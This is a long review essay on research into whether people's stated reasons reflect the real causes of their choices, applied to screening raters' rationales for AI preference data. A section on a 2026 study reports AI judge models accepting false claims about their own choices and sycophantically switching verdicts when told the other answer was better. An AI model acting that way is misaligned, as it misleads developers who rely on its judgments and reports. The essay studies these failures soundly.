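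The most damaging criticism of the stocking experiment is that position may have mattered only because it set the order in which shoppers compared the pairs. Newell and Shanks (2014) develop this argument, which comes from Smith and Miller, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers usually look at things one at a time from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett (1978) had confirmed that these shoppers did. If they preferred each new pair whenever it was at least as good as the last, they would end up choosing the last of the four identical pairs, on the far right. They would then have been comparing quality, and they would have been correct to say so. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. To show that the shoppers lacked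 insight, the interviewers would have had to ask whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, but the interviewers didn't ask this.

This is a good argument about the unconscious, but it does little to defend screening. Suppose a rater reads two equally good answers, follows the same rule, and picks the second. "B seemed slightly better" would honestly report what the rater thought, and a reader would find nothing wrong with it, but the order of the answers would have determined the preference label. On Newell and Shanks's account, the rater has made a mistake about quality, which someone could catch by comparing the two answers again but not by reading the reason.

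*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe, with the psychological causes of that process. Even if the distinction is correct, it doesn't solve the problem for a company that screens rationales, because the company needs to know the causes.

A philosophical commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review objects that the experiment practically invited people to confabulate. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair of stockings, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong, which makes the experiment a poor test of self-knowledge. People may be much more reliable when they do have a reason for their choice. The commentary acknowledges that this would be hard to test, because the researcher would need to know the person's reason already.

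The analogy is fair for the stockings, but it doesn't explain the other results. Nisbett and Wilson also showed 378 people four nightgowns that really did differ, and people still chose the one on the right too often. The students who watched the teacher also had plenty of information to judge from. And raters sometimes face a choice like the one between the stockings. When two answers are about equally good and the form doesn't allow a tie, as on the early Anthropic scale, there may be no good reason for the choice, but the rater still has to write a reason.

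Newell and Shanks set out four requirements for a fair question about what influenced a decision. The answers shouldn't depend on irrelevant things such as a wish to please the researcher. The question should be about the information that actually drove the decision, come during the decision or straight afterwards, and give people the cues they need to remember. A box for reasons under each comparison meets the timing requirement. It does badly on the first requirement if the rater's pay depends on what they write, and a bare "Why?" offers few cues.

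Better questions don't always help, though. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. When they asked participants about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", the participants always denied that the other people had affected them. Newell and Shanks could reply that the participants acted on some conscious thought, perhaps that somebody else would help, and that the researchers should have asked about that.

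Newell and Shanks also dispute the claim about outsiders. They cite three later studies in which people predicted or explained their own responses better than observers could, and call Nisbett and Wilson's position far too strong. So people have some private information about their reasons, and a rationale can include things a stranger couldn't have guessed. How much private information they have is still disputed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree that nobody has established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. Replying to critics in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell concede two points that apply to almost any written rationale: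 many questions about awareness pick up knowledge that people may have constructed after deciding, and even when people report a thought at the moment of decision, it is hard to establish that the thought caused the decision.

### Sex, race and respectable reasons

Several experiments use the same design to study influences that people might know about and have a motive to hide. For example, people mind admitting that they preferred an applicant because he was a man, though they don't mind admitting that the position of the stockings affected their choice once they believe it did.

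*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions in which the candidates' sex or race affected whom participants chose. Participants explained their choices by the candidates' qualifications, and gave more weight to whichever qualifications their favourite had. The researchers call this casuistry, meaning specious reasoning in support of a questionable choice. Participants did this whether they were favouring their own group or another one, and they appeared unbiased to others and to themselves.

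In a simple version by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, summarised in the University of California's recruitment slides *Empirically based search practices*, each participant evaluated one applicant for police chief. The applicant was either streetwise or well educated, and either a man or a woman. Participants rated men's and women's credentials as equally strong, but they rated a credential as more important to the job when a man had it, whether he was streetwise or well educated.

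Either statement is a good reason to hire a police chief, since it is about the job and may well be true. A reader who screens rationales one at a time would therefore pass every one of them. The bias appears only when the researcher compares the reasons given for men with those given for women. The same could happen if a rater wanted a particular company's model to win, and praised brevity when its answer was short and thoroughness when it was long.

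Picking raters who consider themselves fair wouldn't help much. In the police chief experiment, participants who saw themselves as more objective were more biased.

People may also form their justifications while they are still making the judgment. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) found that participants' level of prejudice predicted both which candidate they chose and how they justified the choice. In a second study, the justifications arose while participants were evaluating the candidates, not only when they had to defend a choice. Someone who writes "she has more experience" may therefore really have been thinking about experience, so asking for the reason before the verdict wouldn't be enough. Making people commit to their criteria before they see the candidates might do more, as discussed in a later section.

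American courts already screen decisions by their stated reasons. In jury selection, each side can remove some potential jurors without explanation, but since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) a prosecutor may not do so because of race. If the defence objects, the prosecutor must give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Sommers and Norton (2007) tested whether such reasons reveal the influence of race. Students and practising lawyers played the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant and chose which of two potential jurors to remove. Each juror had a possible drawback for the prosecution, and the researchers varied which juror was Black. Participants were more likely to remove a juror when he was Black, but they rarely mentioned race and cited his other drawback instead.

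A judge hearing one of these explanations would be in the same position as a company's reader, except that the judge could also question the person who gave it. Participants in the experiment had no real case to lose. A working prosecutor has a stronger motive to hide the real reason for a challenge, because admitting it would make the challenge fail.

Judges' written reasons may also hide the real cause of a decision. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges just under an hour to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, a difference with no legal relevance. The researchers also varied a precedent. The defendant's characteristics had a large effect on the decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. In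 their written reasons, the judges discussed law and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

The experiment can't show whether the judges were being dishonest. Some may have known that they disliked the defendant and kept it to themselves. Others may have found the arguments for convicting him stronger, much as the students found the cold teacher's accent irritating. Protecting people who are frank might bring out the first group's reason but not the second's, and the written opinions look the same in both cases. Judges also have long training in giving reasons and do so as part of their job, so it would be optimistic to expect more from a rater typing a sentence or two.

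### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

In the experiments so far, people had a respectable reason available. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000), in *Moral Dumbfounding*, studied what happens when an interviewer rebuts people's reasons. They told students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, with consent and contraception, keep it secret, and suffer no harm. Most students thought this was wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the risk of a deformed child, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled it out. Many students gave up one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

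In Haidt's interpretation, people reach the verdict by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If the verdict had depended on those reasons, people should have dropped it when the reasons were refuted. For screening, this suggests that refuting a rater's written reason may not affect the real basis for their judgment. A rater who calls an answer harmful, then learns that the harm they described can't occur, might still think it harmful and write down a different harm next time.

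Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the students had really run out of reasons. Readers don't have to believe a story when it says that nobody was hurt. When the researchers asked, many participants did not accept that the couple's relationship was safe from harm. These participants still had a reason for their judgment, even if the interviewer thought otherwise. Once the researchers excluded people who still held a reason of this kind, they found very little dumbfounding.

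The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests that people who read rationales can mistake a rater's factual error for a pretext. Suppose a rater marks down an answer about mixing cleaning products, writing that "someone could get hurt", and the reader knows that the products are safe together. The rater may still have believed in the danger and marked the answer down for that reason, like the rater who thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia.

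Haidt has written that a moral intuition appears in consciousness without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. Shanks and Newell ask what evidence there is that people weighed anything, since people may have decided on a single consideration. Someone who rejects incest because it is incest has a reason, even if it is short and doesn't satisfy the interviewer. The commentary that compared the stockings to colour vision in the dark similarly argues that the hard or marginal cases used to show dumbfounding are a poor guide to how people ordinarily reason about morals.

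The students who said "I can't explain it" were more accurate than if they had invented a reason, though a reader who flags vague reasons would discard their answer.

### Why there is no overall rate of false rationales

None of the 52 shoppers mentioned position, so the disclosure rate for that influence was zero. This doesn't mean that most explanations are false. The experiments give an idea of how rarely people mention a hidden influence that has affected them, but they don't show how often such influences decide an ordinary comparison. If raters never disclose that the order of two answers affected them, and order decides 50 out of 1,000 comparisons, then at most 50 rationales omit a decisive influence of order. If order decides 300, as many as 300 do. In both cases the company reads 1,000 rationales with no mention of order.

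Researchers choose the materials in these experiments so that the hidden influence can affect the judgment. When the stockings are identical, no difference in quality competes with the effect of position. When two candidates have different but roughly equal strengths, a slight preference for men can decide the choice. If one candidate had been plainly unqualified, sex would have made less difference, and "he has no experience" would probably have been the true reason. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expect people to identify the cause correctly when it is obvious and nothing else looks like a better explanation. Someone who is hit by a stranger will know why they dislike him. Similarly, a rater who rejects a recipe because it calls for bleach will probably know why they rejected it.

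Applying these results to rating work also requires different caution for mere causes than for concealed grounds. The finding about position probably transfers well, because the shoppers had little to gain by hiding its effect and raters are no better placed to notice it. A company can at least randomise the order of the answers so that the effect doesn't consistently favour one model. Whether people admit that sex, race or loyalty to a client influenced them depends partly on what they stand to lose by being frank, which varies between workplaces. Participants in these studies mostly kept such grounds out of their reasons when very little was at stake.

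## Experiments that secretly swap the choice

Comparing groups can show that a hidden influence changed some people's choices, but not whose. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden borrowed a trick from card magicians to catch individuals giving false explanations. They let someone choose between two things, secretly handed over the rejected one, and asked the person why they had chosen it. Anyone who answers without objecting is explaining a choice they didn't make. The researchers call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness."

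### The trick with faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Each participant had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid both cards face down, slid one across the table and sometimes asked why the participant had made that choice. On three trials, a second card with the other face was hidden behind each visible one. The experimenter slid the hidden card across while covering the original with a sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

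Two participants saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps among the other 118. They noticed 46 of these at once, or 13%. Even when people had unlimited time and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% at once. Afterwards the experimenter asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who thought they had noticed something pick out the swapped faces. With all these later claims included, people detected at most 26% of the swaps. Because someone who catches one swap starts looking for more, the researchers also recalculated the rates without the trials that followed a person's first detection. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) gives these rates as 8.2% at once and 20.4% in all. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick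 on them.

The experimenter also asked for reasons on three ordinary trials, so the researchers could compare explanations of real and swapped choices. Coders who didn't know which were which found almost no difference. Both kinds were equally detailed, emotional and confident. People were no more likely to laugh, or to have nothing to say, when explaining a swapped choice. They questioned their own motives more often, but in only 5% of the explanations of swapped choices. The explanations were short, averaging 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, so there was little text in which a difference could appear.

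Some explanations for swapped choices were certainly false, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues give the example of someone who picks a blonde woman and then claims to have chosen her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice. One person holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

People can therefore give a fluent reason for a choice they did not make, so fluency is no evidence that a reason is true. The researchers raise the possibility that people usually invent the reasons for their real choices too, which they call a "radical reading" of their results, but their comparison can't settle it. On an ordinary trial, the person is looking at the face they chose, so someone who says "her smile" may be remembering what attracted them or may have just found something to say. On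 a swapped trial, the person is looking at a face they rejected, so any reason that cites a feature only that face has must be false. The researchers could identify some true and false explanations on swapped trials, but they had no way to do so on ordinary ones.

The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had supermarket shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and choose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers sampled their choice again and explained it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Small changes in the material can greatly affect detection. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces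 but only 18% between sad ones.

### Reversed moral opinions

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tried a similar trick on moral opinions. People might be expected to know which moral opinions they hold, whereas few care much which of two strangers is more attractive. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism.

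The original statements were on a slip of paper stuck lightly to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out three of their answers, two of them reversed, and explain them.

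People objected at once to 48.6% of the reversals on current issues and 33.8% of those on general principles. This is much better than the result with faces, but 69% of participants still accepted at least one of their two reversals. People were more likely to object when they had rated a statement more strongly, but they still failed to detect 31.4% of the reversals when they had given the most extreme rating possible. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than others.

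Of the participants, 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Three judges read transcripts with any mention of the rating's direction removed, and estimated each rating from the arguments. Their estimates correlated at 0.71 with the false ratings for accepted reversals, and at 0.59 with the real ratings for ordinary answers. Checking that a rater's reasons fit the recorded rating would therefore not have exposed these reversals.

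The arguments may have been sincere. Someone who opposes email surveillance may also believe that it catches terrorists, and can say so when asked to defend it, even though that belief wasn't the reason for their rating. The experimenter also restated the false position before asking for an explanation ("so you do agree that…?"), which may have encouraged people to go along with it. Hall and colleagues reply that they had made objecting easy, since anyone can misread a form, and that people seemed truly surprised when they learned of the trick.

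### Defending a swapped choice can change the next one

If people were only going along with a swap, they should return to their original preference when they next had the chance. To test this, Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013). After explaining a choice, participants rated both faces for attractiveness. They later saw all the pairs again and chose again, with no tricks.

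On ordinary trials, people chose the same face again 93.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% on swapped trials. The figure was 82.5% when they had noticed the swap and 43.8% when they hadn't, so after an unnoticed swap they chose the face they had originally rejected more than half the time. People probably miss swaps most often when they have only a slight preference, and they might have changed their minds about those pairs anyway. But this can't explain the overall difference between ordinary and swapped trials, because the researchers decided which choices to swap.

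The change also lasted until the end of the session, when participants rated every face separately. Faces they had originally rejected averaged 5.2 out of 10 if the experimenter had presented them as chosen, and 4.6 otherwise. The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from defending the choice, since participants had also held the face, believed they had chosen it and rated it.

A company that checks its raters by having them repeat some comparisons may miss wrongly recorded choices. A rater who has already accepted and defended such a choice may choose the same answer the second time.

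### Swapping AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), Wu tried the swap on people comparing AI answers. Wu recruited 50 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed a single answer under a heading that said the participant had selected it as the better one, and asked for a written reason. Each participant saw four of these pages with the answer they had rejected. The page didn't label the answer A or B, and participants could no longer see the other one.

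Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by Wu's measure. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. When participants didn't object, their reasons were about the same length as their reasons for real choices and took about as long to write. Wu also used AI models to identify which answer each reason described.

| What the written reason described | Number | Share | Example |
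|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that were only in the chosen answer |
| The swapped-in answer | 42 | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps that was only in the swapped-in answer |
| Neither answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one comparison, the user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

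However, only 42 of the reasons were clearly about an answer the participant had rejected. Among the 111 reasons that didn't mention a swap but were specific enough to trace, 62% described the answer the participant had chosen. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that participants had just read both answers, saw no need to read one again, and wrote from memory, in which case their reasons may have been true. So the 91% is the share of swaps that participants didn't object to, and the share of invented reasons could be much lower.

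The design also made swaps easy to miss. Participants saw the rejected answer alone, whereas professional rating tools often keep both answers on the screen. Only an explicit objection counted as detection, so a participant who wrote that the displayed answer was poor was recorded as not noticing the swap. Many comparisons may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

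AI models did the coding, and the figure of 18 is more reliable than the split between 69 and 42. Two models agreed on every case of explicit objection, which is easy to recognise. Tracing a reason to one of two answers is harder, and a second round with three more models changed 13 classifications. Wu reports checking all the classifications manually, but also says that human validation of a sample would increase confidence in them.

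The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the original labels were wrong. In an ordinary project, the software records the label when the rater clicks, and nobody swaps it afterward. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object "produce the same corrupted training signal", but this could happen only if the recorded label was already wrong.

Wu mentions a real case of such an error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, where correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Written reasons could help catch mistakes like this. Suppose faulty software had recorded and displayed the wrong answer in all 200 of Wu's swapped trials. A reader who compared each reason with the two answers could have found signs of trouble in 87 of them, the 18 objections and the 69 reasons that described the other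 answer. Wu is too pessimistic in writing that the pipeline can't distinguish these kinds of justification, since the AI coders did so for most of the reasons.

### AI judges told that they chose the other answer

Developers sometimes use AI models as raters, so Wu also tested fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. A follow-up message then calmly stated that the model had preferred the answer it had rejected, and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

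The models had an advantage over the human participants because their first reply was still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a letter in that reply, with no reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But six models still rejected the statement almost every time, and one became less likely to accept it. Some models seem to rely on the reasons in their earlier reply to reject the statement, while others can reject it using only the letter and the original answers.

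Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was weak. But Wu counts a preference as weak if it differed from the human label, and a preference can differ from that label and still be strong.

In another test, Wu told the models correctly what they had chosen, then said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median rate of switching was 91.4% across thirteen models; a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. This is sycophancy rather than choice blindness, because the message was accurate about the model's choice. It still matters for anyone who collects reasons from AI judges. If the prompt reveals which answer the user prefers, the judge may supply reasons for that answer.

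None of these tests shows whether a model made its first choice for the reasons in its first reply. A model that rejects a false statement about its choice has read the conversation correctly, but it may have chosen the longer answer for its length and written that the answer was clearer.

### Training on flipped labels

To see how wrong labels affect training, Wu randomly flipped some of the labels in 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on them, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). Wu then tested both models on comparisons with unflipped labels. Outcome accuracy is how often a reward model picks the answer that the human rater picked. The last column shows how often DeBERTa ranked a pair differently after training on flipped labels than after training on the original ones.

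| Labels flipped | Loss of outcome accuracy (points) | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy changes less than the rankings do because some of the changed rankings are corrections. At 10%, the figures imply that about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

Wu puts more weight on the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. This gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap can shrink this much while accuracy barely changes. Suppose raters choose A over B 80% of the time. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the gap nearly halves to 0.75, but A still scores higher. With enough data,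 random flips would reverse the order only if they affected more than half the labels. A smaller gap is therefore less alarming than it sounds, although with limited data the reward model starts to get close pairs wrong.

In a more practical test, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests, had the reward models choose the best, and scored the winners with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. Choosing with that same model raised the score by 0.335, while choosing with a model trained on 50% flipped labels produced effectively no gain. This is expected, since half-flipped labels contain no information about which answer raters preferred. But the flawed model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. No people judged the winning answers, so the test measures agreement with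 a reward model rather than quality directly.

Flips do more damage when they affect the closest comparisons. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently, compared with 23% when the flipped pairs were the 30% with the largest gaps. This matters because hidden influences probably decide close comparisons more often than clear ones. Position, for example, decided choices among the identical stockings.

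Wu also suggests that reward models trained on bad labels rely more on superficial features such as length, but the evidence is inconsistent. The main text describes the correlation between length and score as growing from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.39 with 50% flipped. These figures can't be compared, because the first is a Pearson correlation, which measures how well the points fit a straight line, and the second is a rank correlation, which considers only their order. The Pearson correlations in the appendix are 0.16 with no flips, 0.29 at 30%, and 0.15 at 50%, which supports a growing reliance on length up to 30% but not a steady rise through 50%. The rank correlation does suggest that a model trained on pure noise, with half the labels flipped, still tends to rank longer answers higher.

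Whether or not choice blindness causes bad labels, these experiments are a warning about how to judge screening. A company that discarded a tenth of its labels because raters gave bad reasons for them might see almost no change in outcome accuracy, even if it had removed real errors.

### Guided recall before seeing the card again

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that people miss swaps partly because of how researchers question them. They repeated the card trick with 30 students, each of whom faced up to three swaps. For two of these, the interviewer handed over the card and asked why the student had chosen it. For the other, the student got the card face down and went through a guided interview of 17 to 45 minutes before looking at it.

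The interviewer helped students recall the moment when they saw the two faces and describe which face they looked at first, what they looked at next, and what happened just before they pointed. The students turned over the card only after describing this. The interviewer never asked "why", because that question tends to produce justifications.

Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after a guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one, including swaps they mentioned only later. When they first saw the wrong face, they objected to 8 of the 25 swaps after an interview and 5 of the 48 without one. Even after a long effort to remember their choice, students did not object to most swaps straight away.

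The interviewer also performed the swaps, so knew what students were about to see on the card. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this as matching the original experiment, and say that recordings let them check that the interviewer never hinted at what the faces looked like. Still, an interviewer who hopes a student will notice the swap might keep questioning them until the memory is vivid.

Students could detect a swap just by remembering which face they had chosen, so detecting it doesn't show that they knew why they chose it. Spending twenty minutes recalling the face should help them notice a swap, even if their account of their reasons is wrong. The interviews produced much fuller accounts, averaging 2,900 words against 208, which described how students compared the faces as well as what they liked. But the researchers had no independent record of how the students decided, so they couldn't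 check those descriptions.

The experiment suggests that people know more about their choices than they reveal when someone hands them a card and asks why. A rating project could not spend half an hour on each comparison, but it could ask raters what they noticed in each answer before showing them the chosen one again.

### Noticing without objecting

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer then showed the rejected photograph instead of the chosen one for five seconds before participants explained their choice. Participants objected to 56.4% of these swaps, a far higher share than in the original card trick.

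Before revealing the swaps, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures. After hearing about the swaps, participants tried to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet of all 30 pairs. They identified 84% of the affected pairs and wrongly picked about 3% of the others. Of the 138 swaps they had not objected to, they identified 115.

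Most participants who had objected to only some of the swaps said they hadn't objected to the others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake. Of the ten who had never objected, nine said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

A camera measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Their pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when they didn't object. Grassi and colleagues say there is conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them.

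The evidence that people noticed the swaps is strong for the colour photographs, mainly because so many people mentioned the changes without prompting. The later identifications are weaker evidence, because someone who remembers explaining a picture of a beach, but knows that they prefer the forest, can work out afterwards that the pictures were swapped. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces like those in the original studies. They objected to 59.8% of swaps, but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had let pass. Their pupils widened even for swaps that they neither objected to nor identified. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten, or their pupils may have reacted to something they never consciously noticed. Researchers who had found similar widening in an earlier study attributed it to mental effort.

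It is unclear how much of this applies to the card trick, where people encountered only three swaps and each seemed physically impossible. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people in a face-to-face experiment may keep quiet to avoid accusing the experimenter. Wu's participants worked online, but nine who had never objected to a swap described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

Some people notice the swap without reporting it, so more people know what they chose than the original detection rates suggest. This is less reassuring for someone reading written reasons, because people who notice the swap may still give false ones. Of the ten people who never objected to a swapped photograph, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Those reasons were as false as confabulated ones, though they don't count as confabulation, which has to be sincere. Grassi and colleagues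 also suggest that some people may have been nearly indifferent and changed their minds when they saw the other picture. Their reasons could then be true of their new preference but not of the recorded choice.

A rating form could include a button marked "this is not the answer I chose". This would make it easier for raters to report a mistake they notice, but wouldn't help those who don't notice it.

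## Studies that compare stated reasons with what predicts people's choices

The stocking and card-trick experiments relied on misleading people. Researchers can also test self-knowledge by collecting many ordinary choices from one person. They estimate how much each feature of the options affected those choices, then ask the person how much each feature mattered and compare the answers with the statistical estimates.

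### Inferring weights from choices

Suppose a rater compares 200 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is accurate and the other contains an error, and one is longer than the other. The rater picks the accurate answer in 90 of the 100 pairs where it is longer, but in only 40 of the 100 pairs where it is shorter.

A researcher can use the Bradley–Terry formula to infer a weight for accuracy, a, and a weight for length, l:

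P(rater chooses the accurate answer) = σ(a + l) if it is longer, σ(a − l) if it is shorter

The rates of 90% and 40% give a + l = 2.20 and a − l = −0.41, so the weight on accuracy (a) is 0.90 and the weight on length (l) is 1.30. Accuracy has 41% of the total weight and length has 59%. Suppose the rater, asked to divide 100 points between the two, gives accuracy 80 and length 20. If that split were right and the total weight were the same, the rater would have picked the short, accurate answer about 79% of the time instead of 40%.

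As in the police chief experiment, each written reason could look reasonable on its own, and the discrepancy would appear only across many choices. The weights describe the rater's general habits, so nobody could tell from them which of the 90 long, accurate answers won because of their length.

The researcher also needs pairs in which accuracy and length vary separately. If the accurate answer had always been the longer one, the researcher would know only that a + l is 2.20, and couldn't tell a rater who cared only about length from one who cared only about accuracy. The weights also depend on how much the answers differ. If all the errors were trivial, even a rater who cared a great deal about accuracy would seem to give it little weight. "Accuracy matters most to me" could then be true of the rater's values in general but not of these 200 choices.

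### Stockbrokers and doctors

Psychologists first used this method on professionals. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked two young stockbrokers to rate 128 imaginary companies on a nine-point scale, from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending buying. Each company had a high or low value, or a rising or falling trend, on 11 factors such as dividend yield and profit margin. Slovic combined the factors so that he could separate their effects. Each broker took home a notebook describing the companies and spent about ten hours rating them all.

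Broker A chose the 11 factors himself, as the fewest he could comfortably base a recommendation on, and gave an elaborate rationale for each. Only six individually had a significant effect on his ratings, though some effects depended on combinations of factors. He had also recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings correlated at just 0.32.

Afterwards, each broker divided 100 points among the factors according to how much each had mattered. Broker A's points came extremely close to the weights Slovic had inferred from the average change in rating that each factor produced. Broker B's were less accurate. Slovic also tried a second measure, based on the square of each effect, and neither broker's points came close to it. Squaring exaggerates the difference between large and small effects. In the example with accuracy and length, it would change the split from 41–59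 to 32–68, even though the ratings were the same.

Slovic suggested that the first measure was better if experts have some insight into their own weighting. That may be true, but preferring the measure for this reason assumes the insight that a test of self-knowledge is supposed to check for.

Slovic also showed Broker A graphs of some patterns in his ratings and asked him to explain them. In one pattern, a high dividend yield had counted in a company's favour when profit margins were falling, and against it when they were rising. The broker replied that a good company with growing earnings doesn't usually pay a large dividend, so a high yield suggests it isn't putting enough money into growth. The explanation is sensible, and he may have been thinking of it when he made the ratings. But he was also explaining something he had just been shown, as people did in the card trick.

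Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, reviewed the early research on how people combine information. Researchers usually concluded from such work that people are poor at describing how much weight they give each piece of information. However, Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that when people were asked to recognise their weights rather than describe them, they could often pick them out from a set. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from the difficulty of expressing a way of judging in numbers.

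Recognition is not always reliable either. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had inferred from their prescribing. A doctor's failure to recognise the inferred policy is therefore weak evidence that they don't know how they prescribe, since they may also fail to recognise the policy they stated.

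Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two estimates of the weights a person gives to different factors, one inferred from their judgments and one based on their own description. Errors in either estimate will make people look less self-aware than they are. For example, if repeating each exercise gave results that correlated at only 0.7 with the first attempt, even someone with perfect self-knowledge would, on average, get a correlation of about √(0.7 × 0.7), or 0.7, between stated and inferred weights.

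### Choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, think that studies from the 1970s and 1980s misjudged people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone weighs all the features. Many people take shortcuts. Someone who always rents the bigger home and ignores its other features may describe this accurately, but a statistical model that assumes they weigh every feature could be wrong about how they choose.

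Morris and colleagues recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, using a table that listed nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and those choosing films later had to watch the trailer for one of their picks. After making their choices, participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute and reported whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, treating every relevant attribute as equally important, or noting which option was better on an attribute without considering by how much.

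The researchers fitted seven models to each person's choices, one that used full weighing and six that used shortcuts. The full-weighing model fit best for only 40% of people. The table shows the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights inferred from their choices.

| Study | Everyone | Without people who used a single attribute | Counting only each person's top three attributes |
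|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

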